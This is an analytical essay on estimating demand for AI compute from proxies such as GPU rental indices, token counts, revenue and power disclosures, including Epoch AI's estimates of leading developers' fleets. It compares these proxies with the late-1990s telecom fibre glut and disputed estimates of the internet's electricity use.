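In early December, renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour according to Ornn, $8.24 according to S&P's new Platts index and $6.62 according to SemiAnalysis. Over three months, the price rose 40% according to Ornn and 20% according to SemiAnalysis. These estimates differ because the companies count different things.

Some indices use advertised prices, which are easy to collect but often higher than what customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, based on 36 listings, while the transaction index stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are also slow to reflect changes in the market. Providers usually fix a price for on-demand chips, which are rented by the hour, and change it only when nearly all the chips are taken or too many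 sit idle, so the price stays flat for months and then jumps. For on-demand chips, the share rented out is a better guide to demand from week to week.

SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the prices of one-year contracts and publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It checks the answers against actual deals, some of which it arranges itself. It therefore sees prices that aren't posted publicly, but it also does business with the firms it surveys.

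SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains a separate hourly index that combines prices from clouds and marketplaces with the contract surveys. The index uses a weighted average that limits jumps when the set of quotes changes. If three sellers ask $2, $2 and $5 and the third drops out, a simple average falls from $3 to $2 even though nobody has changed a price.

None of these indices covers the largest deals well. AI developers rent clusters of 50 or 100 MW, roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on private contracts of four or five years. Hyperscalers also sell mostly through long contracts, while the indices draw mainly on neoclouds.

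The indices cover only a small part of the market, and rents there tend to exaggerate changes in the whole. Suppose customers hold 90 of every 100 chips on long contracts and the other 10 are available for short rental. If total demand rises by 5%, the extra customers have to compete for those 10 chips, and demand for them rises by 50%. Their rents may rise sharply even though the overall shortage is small. Rents can fall just as sharply if holders of long contracts release five chips for short rental.

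### Idle chips and rising rents

In the same spring that SemiAnalysis could hardly find chips to rent, Cast AI found that ordinary corporate clusters use about 5% of their chip capacity. Both can be true if companies keep idle chips because they fear they won't get them back once they give them up.

If ten companies each need 50 chips on average and 100 at their busiest, and are busiest at different times, a provider with 700 chips could probably serve them all from a shared pool, since together they need about 500. But if each company tries to reserve 100 chips for fear of running short, only seven of them get any. Half of the provider's chips are then idle on average, while the other three companies have none and offer to pay more. As rents rise, the seven companies with chips see more reason to keep them.

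In early 2026, SemiAnalysis saw companies refuse to give up on-demand chips even as rents rose, and AI developers renew contracts on older chips that would otherwise have returned to the market. It also saw neoclouds buy hardware early to avoid expected price increases, and this early buying raised prices further.

TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* adds another motive, that owning chips impresses investors. Its author works for io.net, which runs a network for sharing idle chips, and gives no evidence of how common this motive is. The article also wrongly applies Cast AI's figure to the large AI developers.

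Whether chips held this way count as demand depends on what the estimate is for. A lender should count all of them, because a reserved chip earns its owner the same rent whether or not it is busy. A utility should count them only in part, because an idle chip draws less power. Someone forecasting demand in 2028 should be cautious about counting them, since companies that hold chips out of fear will release them when the fear passes. In the example, the ten companies' reservations would fall from 1,000 chips to about 500, even though no company would be doing less work.

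Something like this may have begun. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported on December 3, 2026 that, according to brokers, AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers. These servers look like new supply on the market, although nobody has built anything. Subletting by itself is ambiguous, because SemiAnalysis had also heard of tenants doing it in the spring, when they could profit from the shortage. Falling rents make the later cases look more like surplus.

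Anthropic's decision not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s is weaker evidence. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had at least a million H100e at the end of 2025, so the returned chips are at most 5% of that. Anthropic may be replacing them with newer ones. SpaceX's asking price is better evidence about the market. SpaceX offered the chips for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current rent.

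### Tokens, revenue and vacancy

Token counts measure actual use more directly than chip rentals do. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) cited Google's figure of 1.2 billion tokens a second and an estimate by the research group Exponential View of about 5 billion a second worldwide. Both were growing roughly tenfold a year. Epoch AI estimated that global inference capacity, for a fixed model and request length, was growing only 3.4-fold a year, and concluded that a shortage was probably near.

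But the amount of computation per token varies. A large model needs far more than a small one, and reading a token of a user's text takes less than writing a token of the reply. If users send eight tokens for each one they receive, only about 130 million of Google's 1.2 billion tokens are output. The length of requests matters even more. Epoch AI calculated that the world's Blackwell chips, all running the model Kimi K2.6, could write 20 billion tokens a second in reply to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in reply to requests of 128,000.

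Epoch AI also tried to estimate how many tokens people would want if AI use spread. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly let some engineers spend up to $300 a day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. That range overlaps with the capacity estimate, so the comparison can't show whether there is a shortage. The upper end also assumes that engineers always reach Apple's spending limit.

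More recently, use has grown much faster than spending. In November 2026 the number of paid tokens rose by 79% from October while the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, compared with 40% the month before, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The compute behind these tokens rose by about 9% if the price fell because each token needed 39% less compute, and by 79% if sellers only cut their margins. Phillips attributes the lower prices to both cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would put the increase in compute between those two figures.

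Phillips also quotes Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expenses company Ramp, who said that the companies using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. Ramp's data covers payments by its business customers, and data from OpenRouter, another common source, covers requests that developers send through its service. Neither includes most consumer use of ChatGPT or Google.

AI companies' revenue is harder to inflate than a token count, but it depends on price as well as use. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". If its average price fell by 20% in those two months, flat revenue would mean it sold 25% more. Customers may also have switched to a rival,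 which would affect who needs the compute more than how much is needed in total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and its growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Differences in accounting can make revenue appear to fall when it hasn't. In September, many outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing it with November's $50 billion would wrongly suggest that revenue fell by 29%.

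The data-centre vacancy rate is the share of rentable space without a tenant. The property firm CBRE put it at 1.6% in the main North American markets in the first half of 2025, a record low at the time. A rate that low is good evidence that space was scarce, but it could barely fall further if the shortage worsened. It also leaves out the buildings that hyperscalers own, and counts a hall as occupied once a tenant has leased it, even if the racks are empty. Similarly, chip bookings count capacity as taken whether or not it is used. SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, but some of them may have been hoarding.

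### When chips do more with each calculation

Efficiency gains let token output grow faster than the supply of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents on long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

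Suppose the use of agents grew 3.5-fold over that year. Capacity for this work would still have grown faster, but an analyst who compared the growth in use with the 2.6-fold growth in compute would conclude that the shortage had worsened.

Rated arithmetic speed is a poor measure here because memory speed often limits inference, especially with the long texts agents work with. In Epoch AI's May estimates, total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and compute 3.4-fold. Software can also raise output without new chips. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which raises total output 1.6- to 2-fold. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, so better software could still get much more from the same hardware.

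Optimists expect cheaper tokens to increase total demand for chips. They cite the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that using coal more efficiently would lead people to burn more of it. For AI, this requires a price elasticity of demand for tokens above 1. If each token needs half the compute and costs half as much, people have to use more than twice as many tokens before they need more chips.

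November's figures imply an elasticity of about 1.2 if the price cut caused all the extra use. But AI use was growing anyway. If it would have risen by 30% that month at unchanged prices, the elasticity was only about 0.65, low enough that an efficiency gain would have reduced the need for chips. According to Internetua, OpenRouter's data suggest the Jevons effect is weakening.

The investor Leopold Aschenbrenner disputes the premise that AI has a limited set of tasks to saturate. He expects self-improving AI to create so much new work that renting a chip will cost hundreds of dollars an hour. He has a large stake in Anthropic, and rents near $9 an hour neither confirm nor refute his forecast.

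### Reading the signals together

The evidence for 2026 as a whole fits the first row of the table below. The evidence from November alone fits the third, fourth and seventh rows, and more than one of these may apply.

| Signals | Readings they allow |
|---|---|
| Capacity up, rents up | Demand grew faster than supply; some of it may be hoarding |
| Capacity up, listed prices flat, chips sold out | Sellers are rationing, so capacity is a lower bound on demand |
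| Capacity up, rents down, tokens up | Supply or efficiency grew faster than demand, which probably still grew |
| Rents down, tenants subletting or returning chips | Hoards are shrinking, or some customers have left; total use may be unchanged |
| Capacity flat, rents up, server prices up | Higher costs are holding back supply; demand may not have changed |
| Capacity flat, rents down, tokens down | Demand fell |
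| Tokens up, spending flat | Tokens became cheaper; compute use may have risen or fallen |
| One developer's revenue flat, rents up | Customers switched to rivals, or prices fell; total demand may still be growing |

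## How are several proxies combined into one estimate?

A second proxy can rule out some of the interpretations that the first leaves open. In a detailed public example, Epoch AI estimates the compute available to each leading AI developer using satellite images, chip sales, reported spending and statements about electrical power.

The estimates cover all in-service capacity available to a developer, whether owned or rented. Epoch AI does not model utilisation, so its estimate for OpenAI would have been the same if half of OpenAI's chips had been idle throughout December 2025.

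### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100e

OpenAI has disclosed the year-end power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and, by its own estimate, 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI adjusts the last figure in several steps:

| Step | Central value | 90% range | Reason for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW | OpenAI gave figures to the nearest 0.1 GW |
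| IT or total power | × 0.99 | 0.73–1.05 | OpenAI did not say which it meant |
| Accuracy | × 1.04 | 0.90–1.20 | OpenAI's own total may be wrong |
| *IT power* | *1,950 MW* | *1,441–2,291 MW* | |
| Equipment outside AI servers | 1.14 times server power | 1.00–1.35 | Sites differ |
| Deployment lag | 1 quarter | 0.5–2 quarters | It affects which chips OpenAI had |
| *Compute* | *1.74 million H100e* | *1.25–2.19 million* | |

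Rounding hardly matters for 2025, because an error of 50 MW is less than 3% of 1.9 GW. The same error would be 25% of the 2023 figure. Whether OpenAI meant IT power or total power matters more. Epoch AI puts the chance that it meant IT power at 90%. If OpenAI meant total power and its sites had a PUE of 1.4, its IT power was 1.36 GW.

To convert megawatts to chips, Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales outside China. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia chips and rented them on multi-year contracts, so older chips stayed in the fleet as new ones arrived. Including surrounding equipment, a Hopper chip needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and a GB200 needs 2,090. The GB200 is 2.53 times as fast, so a megawatt can run about 690 H100e of Hoppers or 1,210 H100e of GB200s.

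With 1.48 Hoppers for every GB200, the average is 945 H100e per megawatt. At that average, 1,950 MW would run 1.84 million H100e. The full model gives a lower figure, partly because it includes older A100s, which do less computation per watt. A longer deployment lag also lowers the result, because fewer of the new chips would have been running by December.

### How simulation combines the ranges

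The range for the final answer comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input, with likelier values coming up more often, and calculates the result. It repeats this many times and sorts the results. Epoch AI reports the middle one, the median, as its central estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles as its 90% range. Four draws might look like this:

| Stated power after rounding | IT or total | Accuracy | H100e per MW | Result |
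|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,910 MW | 1.00 | 1.05 | 900 | 1.80 million |
| 1,880 MW | 0.98 | 0.95 | 800 | 1.40 million |
| 1,900 MW | 0.74 | 1.02 | 950 | 1.36 million |
| 1,930 MW | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1,000 | 2.20 million |

In the third draw, OpenAI's figure was total power, with a PUE of 1.35.

Simulation gives a narrower range than multiplying the lowest values and then the highest. For Anthropic, Epoch AI uses 992–1,889 MW of IT power and 747–1,019 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying the extremes gives 741,000 to 1.92 million H100e. The simulated range is 842,000 to 1.72 million, because few draws have both inputs near the same extreme.

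The range would be wider if the two inputs tended to be high or low together, so the person running the simulation has to decide how strongly they are correlated. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's spending in 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5, presumably because a misunderstanding about what the figures cover would affect both years. It draws the sizes of Google's Nvidia and TPU fleets independently, but acknowledges that this is a simplification.

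A 90% range produced this way depends on the input ranges, not on how often such estimates have been right. Epoch AI says that some of those inputs involve guesswork. For example, the 90% chance that OpenAI meant IT power is a judgement.

### The same fleet from its cloud bills

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. An analyst can convert spending into compute with

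H100e = annual rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Estimating the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, when it was largest, requires the annual rate of spending at that point. If spending grew smoothly, that rate was about $24.4 billion. At $1.70 an hour for each H100e, this pays for 1.64 million H100e, which is also the median in Epoch AI's spending model. The year's total spending of $16.3 billion would give 1.1 million, which is closer to the average fleet during the year.

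| Date | From power | From spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The spending estimate is 6% below the power estimate for 2025 but 32% above it for 2024. If spending grew smoothly, it had reached a rate of $10.2 billion a year by the end of 2024. To get only 384,000 H100e for that money, OpenAI would have had to pay about $3 an hour for each, which is high for such a large customer. But its older chips probably cost more per H100e, and the bill may have included more than chip time. Spending may also have risen mostly in late 2025, in which case the rate at the end of 2024 was lower.

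The mismatch matters most for measuring growth. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power figures, but 3.2-fold according to the spending figures.

### What agreement is worth

The close match for 2025 is partly luck. If both ranges are right and the errors are unrelated, the two estimates should come within 6% of each other only about one time in six. A gap as large as the one for 2024 should occur about 40% of the time, so it does not suggest that either method is flawed.

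Agreement is also weaker evidence when the errors are related. If two estimates each have a typical error e, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is

e × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

Averaging two estimates that each have an error of 30% reduces the error to 21% if their errors are independent, but only to 28.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Adding more estimates with the same correlation helps little, since the average of a hundred would still have an error of about 27%.

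The two OpenAI estimates share some inputs, including an assumed chip mix. The power estimate uses the mix to convert megawatts into H100e, and the spending estimate uses it to convert the price of a chip-hour into the price of an H100e-hour. If OpenAI had more Blackwells than Epoch AI assumed, both estimates are probably too low.

The spending estimate also influenced the power estimate. Epoch AI explained in May 2026 that it interpreted OpenAI's gigawatt figures as IT power partly because this agreed better with the spending estimate, which was based on chip-hour prices. Interpreting them as total power would have given just over a million H100e, below the spending estimate's 90% range. It is sensible to use the spending estimate to choose between the two interpretations, but the agreement between the estimates is then not independent confirmation of the power estimate.

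Epoch AI reports the power estimate and uses spending as a check, because OpenAI disclosed its year-end power directly. It could instead take a weighted average that favours the more precise estimate. The two ranges imply typical errors of about 17% for power and 23% for spending. If the errors are independent, the most accurate average gives power a weight of 64% and comes to 1.70 million H100e. If their correlation is 0.75 or higher, including the spending estimate would not improve accuracy. Nobody knows the correlation, so relying on the power estimate is reasonable.

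Nvidia's annual report provides a weaker check. It mentions an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, that contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of the 13 million or more that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That share is consistent with the report's description, but a share of 8% or 20% would be too.

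### Why Anthropic's power and spending disagree

OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, or 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW. Yet Anthropic's reported spending on cloud compute that year was $6.8 billion, or 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI lists four possible reasons for the difference between the two percentages: growth late in the year, cheaper chips, chips that do less computing per watt, and differences in accounting.

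Late growth can explain only a small part of the gap. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a rate of $12 billion a year. That was 49% of OpenAI's rate at the end of 2025, and Anthropic's rate that December was probably below $12 billion.

Less efficient chips explain a little more of the gap between Anthropic's compute and OpenAI's. Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which probably made up about half of Anthropic's fleet by power, deliver about 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the mix of Nvidia chips and TPUs in the rest. Epoch AI therefore puts Anthropic's compute at 1.19 million H100e, or 68% of OpenAI's. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

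The remaining gap would close if Anthropic paid at least 28% less than OpenAI for each H100e-hour. That is plausible, because Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar speed. But the price Anthropic pays also includes the cloud company's profit.

Adjusting for one known accounting difference widens the gap. Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell its models to their own customers, which is roughly 10% of its total compute spending. OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft. Without that 10%, Anthropic's spending would have been about 38% of OpenAI's.

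Both figures for Anthropic are estimates rather than direct disclosures. The 1.4 GW comes from a competitor that was trying to impress investors with its lead, so it had more reason to understate Anthropic's capacity than to exaggerate it. Epoch AI calculated the $6.8 billion by adding a reported $4.1 billion for training to $2.7 billion that it inferred from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin.

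Satellite evidence favours the larger of the two fleets, with over a million H100e at a lower price per chip than OpenAI paid. Amazon built a campus in Indiana for Anthropic that held about 470,000 H100e of Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi with another 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic too. At OpenAI's price of $1.70 an hour, Anthropic's spending would have paid for only 720,000–810,000 H100e. If Anthropic used both sites, that would leave 50,000–140,000 H100e for all the other chips it rented from Amazon and Google, which seems too few.

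### Scale factors and directly observed cases

Statisticians describe this kind of problem with a measurement model, in which each proxy reflects the same hidden quantity:

proxy = scale factor × hidden quantity + error

If the hidden quantity is the number of H100e, the scale factor for power is the watts each one needs, and the scale factor for spending is its annual cost. The proxies alone cannot determine these factors, because doubling the hidden quantity and halving every scale factor would fit the proxies equally well. For example, 1,900 MW can run 1.73 million H100e if each needs 1,100 watts, or 1.27 million if each needs 1,500 watts, and more precise meter readings would not show which figure is right.

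An analyst therefore needs some cases where both the proxy and the hidden quantity are known. For example, CoreWeave disclosed the chips and the megawatts it added in 2024, and Amazon disclosed its Trainium2 count, which led Epoch AI to correct its estimate. Economists working on the Li Keqiang index faced the same limit. They got the relative weights from night-time lights but had to take the level from official GDP.

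Proxies can reveal more about their own errors. With three proxies whose errors are unrelated, the share of the first one's variation that comes from the hidden quantity is

(r₁₂ × r₁₃) ÷ r₂₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second proxies, and so on. If the correlations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the share is 90%. But if the first two proxies share an error, r₁₂ rises and both look more reliable than they are. The method also needs many observations, and OpenAI has disclosed its power for only three dates.

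### The leading developers' share of world compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five developers at the end of 2025. The figures below are from the current version of the model, which has a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI:

| Developer | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
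| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo and Amazon's sites |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about two sites |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because its parent company has disclosed many of its chip numbers. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are much wider, although analysts know fairly well how many chips their parent companies own. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which perhaps 69% were in service. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind and its models used 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

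5 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57%) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The two percentages are mostly guesswork. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of all Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement, because together they would leave only 10% for every other internal use, including consumer chatbots, search and advertising. For Meta's lab, Epoch AI assumes a share of 33–80% and calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy".

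Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together held about 20–30% of the world's AI compute in service at the end of 2025. The September figures support this estimate. They add up to about 3.6 million H100e, which is 22% of the world total if chips took one quarter to enter service and 30% if they took two. Including the compute that Microsoft and other cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could raise the share by up to 5 percentage points.

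Epoch AI also concluded that the five developers together probably had less than half of the world total. The developers' September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 51% of the 12 million in service with a two-quarter lag. But a longer lag would also mean that Google and Meta had fewer chips running, which lowers the five developers' share to about 47%. The lag is another shared input. It affects both the developers' compute and the world total, so an analyst has to change it in both places.

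A company's share of computing capacity can differ greatly from its share of the calculation done. SpaceXAI had about 4% of the world's compute in service. If its chips ran at 11% of peak speed, as the leaked memo reported for early 2026, and everyone else's averaged 30%, it did about 1.5% of the world's AI calculation. Capacity also doesn't measure customer demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and the rest for research and training.

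Epoch AI's figures by developer stop at the end of 2025, apart from partial evidence for 2026. SpaceX's two Memphis sites had reached about 1.4 million H100e by mid-2026, but only about 1.1 million were available to SpaceX's own lab after the rental to Anthropic. Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to roughly quadruple its compute during 2026, and the world total to roughly triple.

Spending gives a less clear answer. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimated that OpenAI's spending grew threefold, compared with fourfold for Anthropic. If both developers paid 30% more per H100e-hour than a year earlier, Anthropic's compute grew 3.1-fold and OpenAI's 2.3-fold. World capacity grew about 2.6-fold, so Anthropic's share would have risen and OpenAI's would have fallen slightly. OpenAI's share could still have risen if long contracts kept its prices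 from rising as much, or if newer chips gave it more compute per dollar.

Some analysts expect Anthropic and OpenAI's share of the world's compute to rise much further. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), that the two companies earn more from each chip and can therefore outbid everyone else. Epoch AI calculated that if they started with 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world total, they would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

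## How have such inferences turned out in the past?

Predictions that a few developers will soon hold most of the world's compute assume that a recent growth rate will continue for several years. Telecoms companies made the same assumption in the late 1990s, based on two years of growth, and built networks for traffic that did not come. During the same boom, two analysts greatly overestimated how much electricity the internet used. In early 2025, many investors made the opposite error when they took cancelled leases and a cheap Chinese model as signs that demand for compute was about to fall.

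### Internet traffic and the telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, telecoms executives, analysts and government officials repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5-fold a year. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, Wall Street Journal, 2002) traced the claim to UUNet, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom. A 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist for the figure, and the US Commerce Department repeated it in 1998.

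The claim had been true for a short time. Traffic on American backbones, the long-distance links between networks, grew about 100-fold in 1995 and 1996, as web browsers brought in the public. But the white paper used no data from after 1996. People Dreazen interviewed said UUNet also routinely counted its fibre capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone and said the figure described its network's capacity, which it was expanding to meet a flood of orders. Even by WorldCom's account, people who repeated the figure mistook installed capacity for use.

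Carriers published almost no data on internet traffic, so Coffman and Odlyzko (1999), two researchers at AT&T Labs, estimated it from other sources in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*. They started with about 20 million household accounts. Each spent 25 hours a month online and downloaded around 5,000 bits a second during that time, for a combined total of roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. Offices had more computers than homes, so all traffic probably came to at least 2,000 terabytes a month. The public exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another, carried 1,200 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, and their traffic was growing by about 100% a year.

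Andrew Odlyzko continued the series until 2002:

| December | Traffic on US internet backbones, terabytes a month | Growth since the row above, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | About 90-fold in two years |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2.2-fold |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.1-fold |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 2.0-fold |
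| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 2.0-fold |

Coffman and Odlyzko used "doubling" to mean growth in internet traffic of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year. Even that wide range was precise enough to rule out growth of more than 1,000%. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) also ruled it out with simple arithmetic: if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each American user would have been receiving 5 million bits a second around the clock by the end of 2000. Most home users had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second.

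WorldCom's statements were inconsistent. In early 1998 an executive said that the company's internet revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of UUNet's links was growing tenfold. Both could be true if prices had fallen by about 80%, but UUNet had not cut its prices recently.

### Did new capacity create its own traffic?

Optimists expected traffic to fill the new networks. Jack Grubman, a prominent telecoms analyst, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". That year Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States and announced that brisk use of the new line was evidence of suppressed demand. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. The old link had been holding some users back, but utilisation fell from just under 60% on weekdays to about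 35%.

A longer record comes from SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. According to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*, traffic from the United States to Switzerland grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while the link's capacity grew by 165% a year. Over that period traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so using capacity as a proxy would have overestimated traffic growth by a factor of five. When SWITCH tripled the capacity of a badly congested link in late 1998, traffic grew faster briefly, then returned to its usual growth rate.

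Across the United States the gap was far larger. Odlyzko (2002), in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, calculated that carriers had five times as many miles of long-distance fibre at the end of 2001 as at the end of 1997, and that new equipment allowed each fibre to carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity had therefore grown about 500-fold. Demand had grown only about fourfold, because the internet was still a small part of the network:

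| Use | Bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Companies' private data lines | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

Investors had assumed a false growth rate for the internet and then applied it to everything else.

### How much fibre stayed dark, and for how long?

Estimates of how much fibre was in use after the crash vary with what they count. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that 5% of the fibre in the ground was active, and Dreazen put the share at 2.7% a year later. Each fibre can carry many channels of light, and Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cited an estimate that carriers were using 10% of fibres and had lit 10% of the channels on those, or about 1% of the total. Internet traffic was 5–15% of the backbone capacity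 that already had working equipment.

The smallest percentages exaggerate the waste, because digging a trench costs far more than the fibre that goes into it, and a carrier that expects any growth will lay spare strands. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* adds that carriers swapped and leased many routes among themselves, and that the overbuilding looks much more moderate when each carrier's total includes only the miles it owned. Prices and bankruptcies are better evidence of a glut. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, or 88% in all, and most long-haul data carriers filed for bankruptcy protection.

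The consultancy TeleChoice disagreed that there was a glut. In a study described in eWeek's *Study*, it found that 14 of 22 routes between major cities were already running at 70% of capacity, and it forecast that traffic would use up most of the available bandwidth within three years. These findings are hard to reconcile with the much lower figures above unless TeleChoice counted only equipment already in operation. Heavy use of that equipment is weak evidence of scarcity, because a link's owner can add channels to the same fibre without digging.

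Between 1997 and 2001, the ratio of potential capacity to demand rose about 125-fold. If carriers had added no more capacity, the ratio would have returned to its old level in seven years if demand doubled annually, or in 14 years if demand grew 40% a year, the rate one WorldCom executive expected for 2003. By 2006 carriers were lighting some of the dormant fibre, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006). The excess lasted longer across the Atlantic, where companies laid ten cables between 1998 and 2003, at a cost of $10 billion, and then none for 12 years. When the next cable was about to open in 2015, customers were using about 20% of the potential capacity between New York and London, according to International Business Times' *Hibernia Networks Bets Speed Of New Fiber Optic Cable Will Win Customers*.

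Much of the fibre laid during the telecom boom may never have been used. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, Odlyzko (2023) gives an impression, drawn from people in the industry, that carriers left it dark because better fibre came on the market, and pulled the new fibre through empty ducts left over from the boom. This is an informed guess, and Odlyzko asked for solid data on it. AI chips lose value much faster than ducts, so waiting for demand to catch up is more costly with chips.

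Global Crossing, which built a transatlantic cable, went bankrupt even though its demand forecast was about right. Its business plan assumed that traffic would double each year, and it roughly did. But the plan also assumed that rivals would struggle to get undersea fibre, ships and permits, and the supposed 1,000% growth attracted many of them. Coffman and Odlyzko found no substantial slowdown in traffic growth between 1997 and 2000, so an analyst who watched only traffic would have missed the warning of the crash, which was the gap between traffic and capacity.

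### The internet's share of American electricity

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that it took about a pound of coal to create, package, store and move two megabytes of data. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999) reprints the article along with a long dispute about it. In the report underlying the article, Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity in 1998 and the whole digital economy 13%, and he predicted that the digital economy's share would reach half within a decade. He wrote the report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of an association of coal users.

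Mills multiplied the number of machines of each type by an assumed power and number of hours. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, went through the calculation line by line, using measured power where they could get it:

| Equipment | Mills, TWh a year | Corrected, TWh a year | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 | 19 kW each with cooling, instead of 250 kW |
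| Web servers | 52 | 2.1 | Five sites per server, and 0.3 kW instead of 1.5 kW |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | One-fifth of the power, and fewer hours |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | A phone company's electricity use per minute of calls |
| Home computers | 31 | 5 | One-fifth of the power, and fewer hours |

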